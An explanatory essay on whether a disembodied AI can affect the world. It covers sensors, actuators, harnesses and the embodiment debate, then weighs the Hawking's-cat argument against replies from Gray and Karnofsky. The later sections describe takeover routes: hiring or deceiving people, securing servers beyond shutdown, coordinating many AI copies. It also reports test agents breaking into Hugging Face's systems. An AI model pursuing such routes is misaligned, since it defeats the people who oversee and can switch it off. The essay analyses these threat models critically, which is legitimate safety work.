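# Whether an AI's body limits what it can do, and what many bodies or sensors would change

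## What counts as a body for a mind made of software

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs that run on servers in data centres. Some researchers warn that more capable successors could do great harm or escape human control. A common reply is that software on a server has no hands, so it can't pick up a wrench or stop anybody from unplugging it. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay that collects answers to this reply, gives a typical version, in which an AI's "options for affecting the real world are very limited" as long as nobody puts it inside robot bodies. The imagined speaker adds that an AI would hardly turn against the people who keep its servers and power running.

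*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an If Anyone Builds It online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers that an AI with an internet connection can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer, and can pay, trick or ask people to do the rest. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a hand, so it helps to define the terms first.

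### Sensors, actuators and the loop between them

*Agents and Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes an agent as a controller, which issues commands, and a body, which carries them out and reports back. A *sensor* is anything that brings a mind information about the world, such as a camera, a log file or a person's report. An *actuator* is anything that turns a mind's output into a change in the world, such as a motor, a payment system or a program interface. The *body* is all the sensors and actuators, physical or software, that the mind can use at a given time. It can therefore grow when someone gives the mind a password to another system.

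A working body also has an *action space*, the set of actions open to the system at one step, and a *control loop*, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and sensing the result. A thermostat has about the smallest possible loop. When its thermometer reads 17 degrees and the dial is set to 20, a rule compares the two and a switch turns the boiler on. Some minutes later the thermometer reads 18 and the cycle begins again. Its action space is just on and off. Control engineers call the room the "plant" and the rule that turns sensor signals into actuator signals the "control law". The University of Illinois course *ECE 486 Control Systems* traces this arrangement back to the governor that James Watt patented in 1788 to hold a steam engine near a constant speed.

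The no-hands objection is partly right, because the thermostat's parts limit what it can do. If a timer replaces the thermometer, the boiler burns for the same hours in a mild week as in a frost. If the thermometer is good but the switch is broken, the reading is accurate and the room stays cold. Even when everything works, no improvement to the rule will cool the room in a heatwave, because the thermostat has nothing to cool it with.

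A command is different from the action it is meant to cause. Poole and Mackworth describe a household program that watches prices and orders toilet paper. Its command to buy 12 rolls at $2.10 may not lead to a purchase, because the message fails, the shop has run out or the price has changed. A body can also do things its controller didn't command. For example, a robot's stop button works whatever the controller commands.

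Here, "mind" means the part of a system that decides and "body" means the part that acts. Both are ordinary machinery. This engineering division doesn't depend on solving the philosophical mind-body problem, which is how thought and experience relate to matter at all. Descartes tried to solve that problem by proposing two substances that meet in the pineal gland. But the engineering division can also mislead. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) likens talk of a software mind inside a hardware body to Descartes' dualism, and objects that performance depends on the two together. A claim about the software's performance alone therefore omits the hardware's contribution.

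Sensors and actuators don't have to be physical devices. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, lists a software agent's sensory inputs as keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and its actions as displaying things on a screen, writing files and sending packets. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) described a working example, a "software robot" named Rodney that operated UNIX, a system people run by typing short commands. Rodney's sensors were commands that return information, such as the one that lists the files in a directory, and its actuators were commands that change something, such as the one that compresses a file.

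Rodney's planner had to distinguish observing the world from changing it. Suppose someone wants to delete a file named "core-dump" and Rodney's goal is to find it. A planner that ignores the distinction can reach that goal by renaming another file, say a draft paper, to "core-dump", and the deletion then destroys the paper. Etzioni and colleagues therefore labelled the effects of each command as observing the world or changing it, and had Rodney use observation when its goal was to find something out. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a later version for the internet, whose actuators included e-mail and file transfer and whose sensors included early search services. Its designers meant it to incorporate new facilities as they appeared.

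A robot doesn't necessarily have more to sense and do than a program. Russell and Norvig describe a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt and can only accept or reject each one. They compare it with a program that runs a news website, learns what its readers want and sells the advertising. The program's environment is much richer. Poole and Mackworth use "embodied" only for agents with a physical body, and so do Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) in *Embodied AI*, a policy paper on robots that run on modern AI. A system that isn't "embodied" in this sense may still have a great many actuators.

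### Model, harness, environment and user

Rodney was one program, planner and all. A present-day system comes in layers, often from different suppliers, and Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of the literature up to 31 August 2026, write it as

S = (M, H, E, U).

M is the model, the trained network that turns input into output. H is the harness, the software around the model that assembles what the model reads, lists the tools the model may call, stores memories, holds credentials, retries failed steps and stops for approvals. E is the environment, which includes whatever the actions affect, such as a practice copy of a website or a live bank account, and the rules about which actions it allows. U is the user or institution that sets the objective and grants the authority to pursue it. People who are affected but delegated nothing are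 outside S, and Zhu and Cai argue that they need their own channels for complaint and remedy.

On this description, the body lies partly in H and partly in E. A payment tool, for example, consists of an entry in the harness and a bank that honours it. The *interface* is the part of the harness that determines which commands a model can give and what it gets back. Changing the interface can alter results even when the model stays the same, so Zhu and Cai treat "model performance" as often a property of the whole system. What a model is authorised to do is separate from what its body lets it do. The instruction "handle my travel" sets no spending limit, so a model whose harness includes an unlimited company card can do far more than its user meant to allow.

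The same review separates three things people mean when they call such a system "better". *Policy competence* rises when the model chooses more suitable actions, or recovers from more kinds of error, through an unchanged interface. *Action coverage* rises when the harness gives the model access to more tools, applications or devices. *Assurance* rises when authorisation, checking, containment and recovery become more reliable. For the thermostat, a better rule would increase competence, adding an air conditioner would increase coverage, and adding a cut-out that stops an overheating boiler regardless of the rule would increase assurance.

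These can vary independently, so a strong model may have no authority to act while a weak one holds broad credentials. Comparing examples they chose, Zhu and Cai find that public evidence documents competence and coverage more directly than assurance, but they don't present this as a measured law. Saying that a model "has no hands" describes its coverage, meaning what somebody has so far connected to it. A customer can connect another tool without retraining the model.

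### One model, four bodies

Suppose someone wants to know whether their tap water contains lead, and gives the problem to the same model in four different setups.

In a text window, the model reads what the householder types and replies in text. It can't see the pipes. If it recommends a test kit, the householder has to buy the kit, fill the vial and type in the result. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents Situated in Environments*, call this kind of arrangement semi-autonomous, because a human may do the perceiving and carry out the task. The householder is both sensor and actuator, and is also an *intermediary*, a person or organisation that carries out an action an AI has requested or paid for. Every step needs this one person's cooperation, so the process stops when they lose interest.

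With a computer, internet access and $200, the model can now read web pages, e-mails and delivery notices, order the kit, write to the water company and book a plumber. Where a service offers a programming interface, the model sends a typed request that names the operation and its details, which the service can check. Elsewhere it works from screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard commands. This method works with almost any software but, as Zhu and Cai explain, makes it harder to establish what a click has done. The model now depends on more people, but each has to do less for it. The householder agrees to a budget, then the shop, the payment company and the courier do their usual jobs, perhaps unaware that software placed the order. Somebody still has to stand at the tap, but the model could hire that person too. Zhu and Cai describe an online marketplace, RentAHuman, through which a program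 can find people, post a task and release the payment.

With laboratory instruments in place of the browser, the model can read the lead concentration directly and change how much liquid goes where, in what order and at what temperature. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed a Model Hardware Standard for this kind of connection. In Zhu and Cai's account, each device gets a driver with simple commands for reading and writing, along with tags that state its enforced safety limits. They report demonstrations with equipment including microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms, but stress that the results came from Anthropic and its partner laboratories without an independent test programme, and that some failures still needed an expert's physical insight. The model also relies on a few skilled people to bring the water sample, load the reagents and keep the instruments calibrated.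 Without a network connection or a budget, it cannot order a new pipe after finding lead.

The robot has cameras and perhaps touch sensors, but it can't detect lead because it has no sensor for it. It can open the tap and fill the vial. The model usually gives a command such as "go to the kitchen", and a separate controller turns it into motor voltages. The results are approximate because wheels slip and stopping takes time. The robot can also knock over the vial or injure the householder. Perlo and colleagues distinguish robots by this capacity for direct physical harm from purely virtual systems, which can cause harm, but not directly in the physical world. Somebody has to let the robot in, charge it and repair it.

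The four set-ups therefore can't be ranked from weak to strong. The robot can get to the tap and the laboratory can produce the answer. The computer with a budget can do neither by itself, but it may well be the quickest way to get the job done, as long as other people do their usual work. An AI also doesn't need a robot to cause harm that is hard to undo. A spilled sample has no earlier version to restore, but a payment to a fraudster or a message sent to the wrong person may be just as hard to reverse.

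### Three claims in one sentence

"Software on a server has no hands" can express any of these:

1. Intelligence cannot arise without a body.
2. Intelligence without actuators has no effects.
3. The body sets the pace and the extent of what an intelligence can bring about.

People who make the objection tend to shift from one of these claims to another. But a person can consistently reject one and hold another, and each needs different evidence.

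The claim that intelligence cannot arise without a body is about how minds form, so testing it means comparing what systems can do after learning with a body and without one. The equipment a system has today doesn't settle the question, because a model could learn in robots and then lose them, or learn from text and get a robot afterwards. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) rejects the claim, defining intelligence by motivation, prediction, a grasp of causality and learning from experience. The dispute is old. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Etzioni made a narrower argument about where researchers should work, replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research.

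An actuator is anything that turns output into change, so the claim that intelligence without actuators has no effects is almost true by definition. Applying it to an actual AI relies on the unstated premise that the AI has no actuators. A chatbot has one if a person reads its advice and acts on it. Defending the premise would require evidence about how people respond to what such systems write, which the fact that a server has no arms doesn't provide. The argument known as Hawking's cat, in which a brilliant physicist cannot get his cat into its carrier, belongs to this part of the debate.

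To measure how much an AI's body affects what it can do and how fast, researchers can hold the model fixed, change its sensors and actuators, and record the results. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, names the differences such a test would look for. "Embodiment gain" is the improvement in capability from connecting a model to physical sensors and actuators. "Asset gain" is the improvement from combining it with restricted resources that its developers and testers did not have, such as specialised hardware or classified data. Neither requires any change to the model, so tests of the model before release can miss both. Goemans and colleagues list embodiment gain among the effects that may become prominent in future, and they acknowledge that asset gain is very hard to estimate because so few people have access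 to the assets.

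## Whether intelligence itself needs a body

If the strong version of the claim that intelligence needs a body is true, a program that only reads and writes will never become generally intelligent, however large it grows. "Body" here has to mean a physical body, because if software sensors and actuators counted, almost every program would have one and there would be little to argue about.

### Dreyfus and Brooks

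The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began his argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) with how people recognise patterns. Listeners recognise a tune by expecting a certain whole, which affects how they hear the parts, and not by checking its notes against a list. Sight works the same way. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh.

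Dreyfus followed the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty in placing these expectations in the body. To learn what silk feels like, for instance, a person has to learn how to move a hand over it. A digital computer has to assemble each pattern from separate, fully specified details, so Dreyfus concluded that it couldn't recognise complex patterns as people do. He thought all intelligent behaviour depended on this kind of recognition.

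On this view, adding wheels and an arm wouldn't help, because the computer would still be working from separate details. Dreyfus allowed that someone might build an artificial embodied agent from parts sufficiently like human ones. His later book *Mind Over Machine* (1986) argues that human-like intelligence would need both a body and a society more or less like ours. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that engineers can work out by routine methods whether a given mechanical arm could intercept a ball in flight. That's a fair answer about arms, but it doesn't address the argument about expectations.

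Rodney Brooks came to a similar view by building robots. His paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which says that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, rather than use typed input and output. His robot Herbert wandered around offices stealing empty drink cans. The parts of its program that produced its behaviour did not send each other messages. When the wheels stopped in front of a can, the arm's program detected that they weren't turning and began to reach. If somebody put a can in Herbert's hand, it took that one instead.

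Herbert is good evidence that a simple controller can be surprisingly capable when it reacts directly to its surroundings, but not that a system without a body can't reason. Brooks called his hypothesis empirical, to be judged on results. He hasn't given up the general idea, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) says he has spent much of his career on it. In his reply to Brooks, Etzioni also argued that software experiments are cheaper and avoid many physical problems that are difficult but peripheral.

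### A human brain in an octopus

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an "intelligence explosion" is impossible, partly because intelligence always belongs to a particular body and setting. In such an explosion, an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until people were far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes and answers the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

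Chollet asks what would happen if someone put a freshly made human brain into an octopus at the bottom of the sea. Would it learn to use eight limbs, or even last a few days? Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. The brain would fail to control the octopus's body.
2. It would fail because it has built-in expectations of a human body, with hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head.
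3. Human intelligence is therefore specialised for being human, as an octopus's is for being an octopus.
4. The same is true of every intelligence, so no mind is general.

Nobody has tried the experiment, so the first premise is a guess, though a reasonable one. The second is plausible too, but built-in expectations can be of different kinds. Yudkowsky explains the difference with a coin. One rule for predicting it always gives heads a 73 per cent chance and never changes. Another is Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails puts the chance of heads at

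(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Suppose Laplace's rule starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, so that, like the fixed rule, it estimates a 73 per cent chance of heads. If both rules are then applied to a coin that lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, the fixed rule stays at 73 per cent, while Laplace's rule falls to about 13 per cent after 1,000 typical flips and below 8 per cent after 10,000. If the brain's expectations about its body work like Laplace's rule, it could eventually learn to live in an octopus's body, though it might well starve before then. Failing within a few days wouldn't show that it could never learn.

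The argument breaks down at the third step. Even if the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, could control only a human body, that would be a limit of the motor cortex alone. People also learn deliberately, which is how they learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, things their ancestors never had to do. Yudkowsky expects that people at a console would learn to control an octopus-like robot better than the motor cortex could by itself. They might also use Keras, Chollet's own machine-learning library, to train a program to move the arms, which Yudkowsky considers the closest parallel to what an AI would do.

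This reply is weaker than it looks because a pilot flies with hands and eyes she has used all her life, in a cockpit engineers designed to suit them. Flying shows that an adult with a working human body can extend it to a strange machine. Chollet's question was closer to whether a newborn brain without such a body would develop at all, and flying doesn't show that it would.

Chollet does have some evidence from child development. He points to feral children, who grow up without human company and, according to him, can no longer acquire language when they return. Yudkowsky answers with the visual cortex, which doesn't develop well without visual input in childhood. Children almost never grew up in the dark, so human brains didn't evolve to develop normally there. The visual cortex's need for light therefore shows which conditions human brains rely on, and a designed mind might not rely on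 the same ones.

He gives the example of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that started from a large store of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none of them and passed human level in three days by playing against itself. Go is a small world with fixed rules, so the example is suggestive at best. But it shows that a system can master Go without learning from earlier human players, which every human master has needed to do.

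The last step depends on what "general" means. Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Those problems include worlds where a thousand heads in a row tell you nothing about the next flip. Our world isn't like that, and a method can be very broad here without being good at everything conceivable. For example, MIRI's reply points out that humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) examines a related assumption, that we can rank minds on one scale with humans as the textbook example of general intelligence. Someone who drops that assumption can agree with Chollet that human intelligence has particular strengths and limits, and still deny that a mind's strengths and limits must come from a body.

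Much of Chollet's argument still holds. Every learner has biases and learns faster where those biases fit, and human minds develop properly only in something like human surroundings. But neither point means that intelligence requires a physical body.

### Grounding without a physical body

Brooks asked that a system's symbols connect to something outside themselves, and that this something be physical. Researchers call the connection *grounding*. Stevan Harnad, who named the grounding problem, compared an ungrounded system to someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which explains each word with more Chinese words.

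A learner can ground its symbols, or tie them to something beyond other symbols, by testing them against an environment with consistent rules. That environment can be digital. A learning program in the place of Rodney, the UNIX softbot, could issue the command to compress a file and then check the file's size. If the size falls every time, the program can connect "compress" with that effect as well as with other words in a manual. *Embodiment*, having a physical body, is another way to get such feedback, but it doesn't guarantee grounding. A robot with a faulty link between its cameras and its concepts is still poorly grounded.

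*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, by Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan, turns this distinction into an argument. They take the four properties by which they define intelligence and ask what each one requires:

- **Motivation** requires treating some states as better than others, and the values have to come from outside the symbols.
- **Prediction** doesn't even require grounding, since language models learn to predict text from text.
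- **Understanding causes** requires acting and seeing what changes.
- **Learning from experience** requires feedback on which results were good, and a way of reaching more of them.

A digital environment can supply all of these, so in their view a physical body isn't necessary. They imagine a language model on a server that must earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It looks for online work, writes small programs to sell, compares the income from each line of business and drops those that earn little. A cooperative human moves the money and gets the model onto websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

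Ma and Narayanan present this as a thought experiment, and its force depends on their definition of intelligence. They accept that physical intuition, a feel for how objects behave, may need a body, but reply that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition. Someone who thinks a general intelligence ought to know that a full cup spills when you tilt it won't accept that definition. Ma and Narayanan also expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodiment, because a consistent simulated world is hard to build. So they argue that intelligence without a body is possible, but concede that a body may be the easier route.

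In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and argues that they don't reduce to one another, so progress on one needn't bring progress on the rest. He lists embodiment and grounding separately. For embodiment, he draws on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who trace abstract ideas to bodily experience. We "grasp" a point, for example, and think of more as "up". He also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who could still reason logically but made poor decisions after losing access to bodily signals.

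That evidence comes from humans, whose brains developed along with their bodies, so it can't show whether another kind of mind would need the same support. Bakshi accepts this and says that the strong claim "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends the more moderate claim that embodied experience provides some mental structures that training on language can't.

His own rules make this awkward, because a constraint belongs on the list only if any general intelligence requires it and a system without it can't learn some substantial class of tasks. If that class is physical work, the constraint amounts to little more than the claim that a mind without bodily experience will be bad at bodily tasks. That may well be true, but it's much less than Dreyfus claimed.

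### Fifty years of predictions

Language models test whether intelligence needs a body better than any thought experiment, because they learned mostly from text and images. They and related systems also test a prediction by Dreyfus, who wrote in 1972 that nobody knew how to begin building a machine that takes dictation, and that further progress was unlikely. He reasoned that people hear the same sound as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect.

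Phones can now transcribe speech from unfamiliar speakers. Dreyfus was right that context matters and that lists of traits wouldn't be enough, but wrong that only a body could supply the context. Today's networks learn context, including relationships between words far apart, from very large numbers of examples.

Language models have also managed conversation, which was supposed to be out of reach. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 study by Jones and Bergen in which models passed the Turing test, a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. Results on understanding other people are more mixed. In work that Bakshi reviews, GPT-4 matched or beat humans on most tasks about what others believe and intend, but another group found that performance fell substantially when testers reworded the questions. He also reports that, up to early 2026, models remained weak at working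 out what would have happened if something had been different.

That weakness doesn't support the strong claim. Bakshi lists causal reasoning separately from embodiment, and says that a system could reason flawlessly about causes without ever having a body. He also cites a 2026 finding from Hu and colleagues that gains from extra trial-and-error training often disappear outside the area that training covered, but this doesn't support the strong claim either. Results like these are reasons to doubt how general today's models are, but they don't show that a body would make them more general.

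A better reply for defenders of the strong claim is that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models may depend on experience they never had. In *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, Matej Hoffmann and Patni (2025) describe the knowledge in such models as largely disembodied, or at best indirectly and shallowly embodied through the human points of view that fill the internet. Harnad makes a related objection to training on pictures as well as text, that a dictionary of words and encoded images is still a dictionary.

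I think this reply is partly right, and no existing language model can be a counterexample to it, because they all learned from a world with people in it.

But the claim then becomes that somebody must once have had a body, which doesn't limit a system that already has the text.

### Moravec's paradox

The older predictions have held up best for physical skill. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that much of what is hard for people is easy for computers, and the reverse. Programs played good chess long before any robot could clear a table. Dreyfus noticed this in 1972, when computers could handle logic but not the pattern recognition that people share with animals. He quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who expected machines to match a flexible central nervous system long before they matched flexible senses, hands or legs. Dreyfus doubted that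 machines could match the nervous system without matching the senses and limbs too.

Brooks gives a version of the usual explanation, which is evolutionary. He dates single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, fish and other vertebrates to about 550 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part, and that language and reason are fairly simple once a creature can sense and move. People don't notice how hard it is to pick up a cup because they inherit most of the ability.

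Brooks was right that sensing and moving are hard, but language models acquired language without first learning to move, which reverses the order he thought necessary. Bakshi calls this a "developmental inversion" and finds it even in recent robots. Two systems he discusses, OpenVLA and pi-0, learned from recordings of real robots at work, but they started from models trained on internet text and images, so they had already learned something about what "cup" and "gently" mean before they moved anything.

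Hoffmann and Patni review robot systems from 2022 to 2024 in which, they find, a large model does nearly everything and the body hardly matters. They call such robots "only weakly embodied". In a strongly embodied machine, the shape and materials do part of the controller's job, and some walking machines need no controller at all. A typical model in the systems they review takes no account of contact forces. It outputs seven numbers, for the gripper's position, angle and opening, between three and ten times a second, which they consider too slow for real tasks.

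They also doubt that more recordings will solve the problem, and illustrate why with a 1963 experiment. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, then placed them in an apparatus in pairs, where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other on a trolley. Both saw much the same things. Later, only the kittens that had walked placed their paws correctly by sight and avoided a visible drop. A robot that learns from a human operator's recordings is partly like the carried kitten, although, unlike the kitten, it may also receive the operator's motor commands. Touch is even harder to learn from recordings. The internet has almost no data on touch, the data depend on the particular hand, and the hand has to explore to collect them.

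The gap remained in 2026. Bakshi wrote in July that advances in language models had not produced advances in controlling bodies. That's too sweeping, given his own account of robots built on such models, but it's fair for fine control of movement. The failures in Anthropic's laboratory demonstrations that needed an expert's insight fit the same pattern. One of Bakshi's predictions would test this properly. He expects no single advance to bring proportional gains in both physical and non-physical tasks within one generation of models, and he would count himself wrong if one release did so with the same trained network and no task-specific training.

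This lag in dexterity suggests that physical skill takes practice with feedback from a body. That body may not have to be physical at first, since robots can do much of their practice in simulation, though what they learn there transfers imperfectly. The lag doesn't support the claim that intelligence as a whole needs a body, because models have kept getting better at language despite it.

Whether intelligence needs a body also doesn't determine what an intelligent system can bring about, or how fast. A model may have learned from text alone how to replace a lead pipe, but somebody still has to cut the old one out, and that takes time. Even if Dreyfus had been right and only a robot could have learned the job, that robot's mind would still need somebody to do the cutting once it was running on a server.

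## Whether a mind without means of action is powerless

The best-known argument that an AI on a server is close to powerless comes from *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about AI risk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski published on his site Idle Words. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book of the same name warns that a machine able to improve itself could overpower humanity. In Cegłowski's summary of that story, the machine gains the means to act by persuading people to give it factories, make DNA to order, or connect it to the internet.

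### Hawking's cat

Suppose that Stephen Hawking, the physicist, whom illness had left almost completely paralysed, wants to get his cat into its carrier. He can model the cat's behaviour and look for ways to persuade it. But if the cat doesn't want to go, Cegłowski argues, Hawking can't make it, and he couldn't have done so even if he had spent his career on cats instead of physics. Cegłowski expects some listeners to find the example unfair to a disabled man. He replies that an AI would start out in much the same position. Spelled out, the argument is:

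1. Hawking is far more intelligent than his cat.
2. He can't pick it up, so he can only try to persuade it.
3. No persuasion works on a cat that doesn't want to go.
4. So a great advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee that one creature can get another to do what it wants.
5. An AI on a server would also have no body, at least at first, and would have to talk people into things.
6. People would be to the AI what the cat is to Hawking.
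7. So the AI might well fail to get people to do what it wants.

The argument depends on a comparison between people and cats that Cegłowski doesn't state outright. He supports something close to it when he says that a vastly more intelligent being might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeats the argument that a mind without means of action is powerless, using it to support a different claim, that intelligence isn't a single quantity that someone can increase. That may be so, but a mind with very uneven abilities could still act through other people, for example by hiring a courier.

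Hawking is cleverer than the cat, but he is limited to persuading it only if he is alone with it. Anyone else in the house could put the cat in the carrier if he asked them to, so the example works only if he has no one to ask and cannot use his arms.

The claim that no persuasion would work assumes the cat's wishes are fixed. Matthew Gray, who answered the talk for MIRI in January 2017, points out that a person with time to train the cat with rewards doesn't need force. They could feed the cat beside the carrier for a week, then in the doorway, then inside, until it walked in by itself. Hawking would still need some actuator to put the food down, but it could be much weaker than a pair of arms.

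The intermediate conclusion, that intelligence doesn't guarantee success, is true whatever happens to the cat, but it is quite weak. It refutes the view that the more intelligent party always gets its way, but that party may still usually do so.

### What an internet connection is worth

Cegłowski describes the AI on its server as "lacking agency in the world". Gray replies that in a modern economy an internet connection is enough to act in the world. An AI doesn't need a body to trade shares, open an e-mail account, send instructions to subordinates, hire freelancers or permanent staff, make a phone call, rent computers or copy a program onto them. If it needed a cat put into a carrier, it could hire someone through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs.

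Everything on Gray's list is an actuator in the sense used here, so his reply refutes the premise for any AI that has a connection and can use it freely. The reply is incomplete, though, because most of the items require more than a connection. A broker requires an account holder with money, a cloud company requires a payment card, and a freelancer may want to know who the client is. The money-making language model that Ma and Narayanan imagined needed a cooperative human for exactly these things.

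The premise is also out of date. In the story that Cegłowski was mocking, the AI has to persuade someone to give it internet access, but companies now sell models with browsers, e-mail and payment tools already attached. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report and an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR both described the incident in August. The agents had no robots, though OpenAI had given them computers and a hacking task.

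Cegłowski's description does still fit some systems, such as a model on an isolated machine whose output nobody reads.

### People and cats

Gray's main objection is that people are easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail through text or speech alone, because people are far more social and often act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. For example, a plumber will come on Tuesday for a promise of payment on Friday.

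The AI's task would often be easier than Hawking's for another reason. Hawking needs one particular, unwilling cat to cooperate, while an AI that wants a parcel moved needs only one of the many people who willingly move parcels for a living.

Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which weakens the suggestion that a very intelligent machine couldn't think like a human. The suggestion would be strong for a mind that had formed without any contact with people. The comparison with Hawking and a cat misses this difference, because Hawking had no writing by cats to learn from. Language models have had mixed results at following other people's beliefs and intentions, but even these are much better than the comparison suggests.

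Some differences between people and cats also work against the AI. A person who gets a strange request can refuse it, or ring the bank to check that it is genuine. If someone discovers that an AI has been paying strangers to do dangerous jobs, people can warn each other, freeze the account and ask for a law against it, whereas a cat that has escaped from a carrier can't tell other cats how it did it. Language makes people easy to hire for ordinary work, but it also makes them hard to use against their own interests for long once somebody has noticed. Experiments on hiring and persuasion would be needed to find out how often people notice.

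Cegłowski doesn't hold firmly to the view that talk is useless. Later in the same lecture, he supposes that an AI might be lazy and do little except use "hyperpersuasion" to get people to bring it brownies. He is joking, but the AI in his example has a physical effect by persuading people to act.

### Einstein's cat and the emus

Cegłowski then argues that even an AI with a body might struggle to get its way. He gives the example of Einstein, a burly, muscular man, trying to put an unwilling cat into a carrier. Einstein would fare badly because he would have to fall back on brute force, which in Cegłowski's view has nothing to do with intelligence, and which the cat can also use fairly well.

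Intelligence adds to force by supplying better tools and choosing when to use them. People get cats into carriers by using a towel, thick gloves or a carrier that opens at the top, and somebody had to think of each of these. Gray makes the same point with a rifle, arguing that designing one and aiming one are both tasks for the mind.

The story of Einstein's cat is also a problem for the story of Hawking's cat. If Einstein, a strong man with two good arms, fails as well, then lacking a body isn't why Hawking failed. In both stories the cat is unwilling, so the argument again depends on whether people would be as unwilling, and as hard to bargain with, as the cat.

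The last version gives the humans numbers and weapons. In the 1930s, as Cegłowski tells it, Australia helped struggling farmers by sending soldiers with truck-mounted machine guns to kill emus. The birds avoided pitched battles, scattered and won. He tells the story for laughs, not as careful history, but it makes the serious point that groups of people with all their technology can fail against far less intelligent animals.

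One failed campaign shows that intelligence, numbers and machine guns weren't enough that time, given the effort Australia was willing to make. Showing a lasting limit would take repeated attempts, with serious resources and a change of method after each failure, all ending the same way. Gray expects the opposite. He argues that repeated encounters favour the side that adapts better, and that people who once fought rats with clubs and cats now have traps, poison and birth control. He thinks we could probably engineer a disease that would kill every rat if we weren't worried about its other effects.

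Rats are an awkward example for him, because there are still plenty of them after all those improvements. Perhaps people can't get rid of them, or perhaps the cost and side effects aren't worth it. We can't tell which from the rats' survival, or from the emus'.

Scattering is a real defence for humans as well as emus. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI-related failures might become catastrophes, gives the dispersal of human populations as one reason why even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't automatically kill everybody. But survival is a limited success, since emus that survive machine-gun fire still can't influence where people put farms.

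### Karnofsky's other planet

Gray also answers Cegłowski's argument that a lone genius can't do much, because civilisations get their power by pooling the intelligence and experience of many people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky answers the no-body objection without assuming a lone genius.

Karnofsky asks us to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as Earth's and growing quickly. They want to bring down our civilisation, but they can act on Earth only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about these people, and therefore about an equally large population of AIs without bodies. Such AIs could recruit human allies, earn money through research and trading, and operate robots and military equipment from a distance.

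Karnofsky assumes that each AI can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. The AIs don't have to be cleverer than people, because the threat comes from how many there are. He relies on an estimate that the computing power needed to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He also supposes that, for some odd reason, people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow them. Assuming this motive is a fair way to ask whether the AIs would win, but it means the argument gives no reason to expect them to try.

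This argument depends heavily on the AIs coordinating. A natural objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. This is right only if the AIs are on the same side, including the ones that people rely on for their defence. The other planet would be much less worrying if a fair number of its people were sending us warnings. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can achieve, since each copy needs hardware, useful information and permissions, and the copies may not coordinate reliably.

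The comparison with people on another planet also leaves out a physical difference, which was the original objection. We can't reach those people, but an AI runs on servers that humans own, supply with power and can switch off. Karnofsky answers this objection separately. He accepts that the threat of being unplugged would make things harder for the AIs, but argues that they would need only a modest amount of property that was safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent servers for them, or the AIs might deceive a company into believing that its machines were still doing its work. They could then make money, buy more computers and build up enough destructive power that people would hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

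He calls this account speculative. Every route in it requires some people to help, give in to threats or overlook what is going on, which people sometimes do. So the argument shows how a large group of AIs without bodies might get some people to do physical work for them, but not that the AIs could manage without people.

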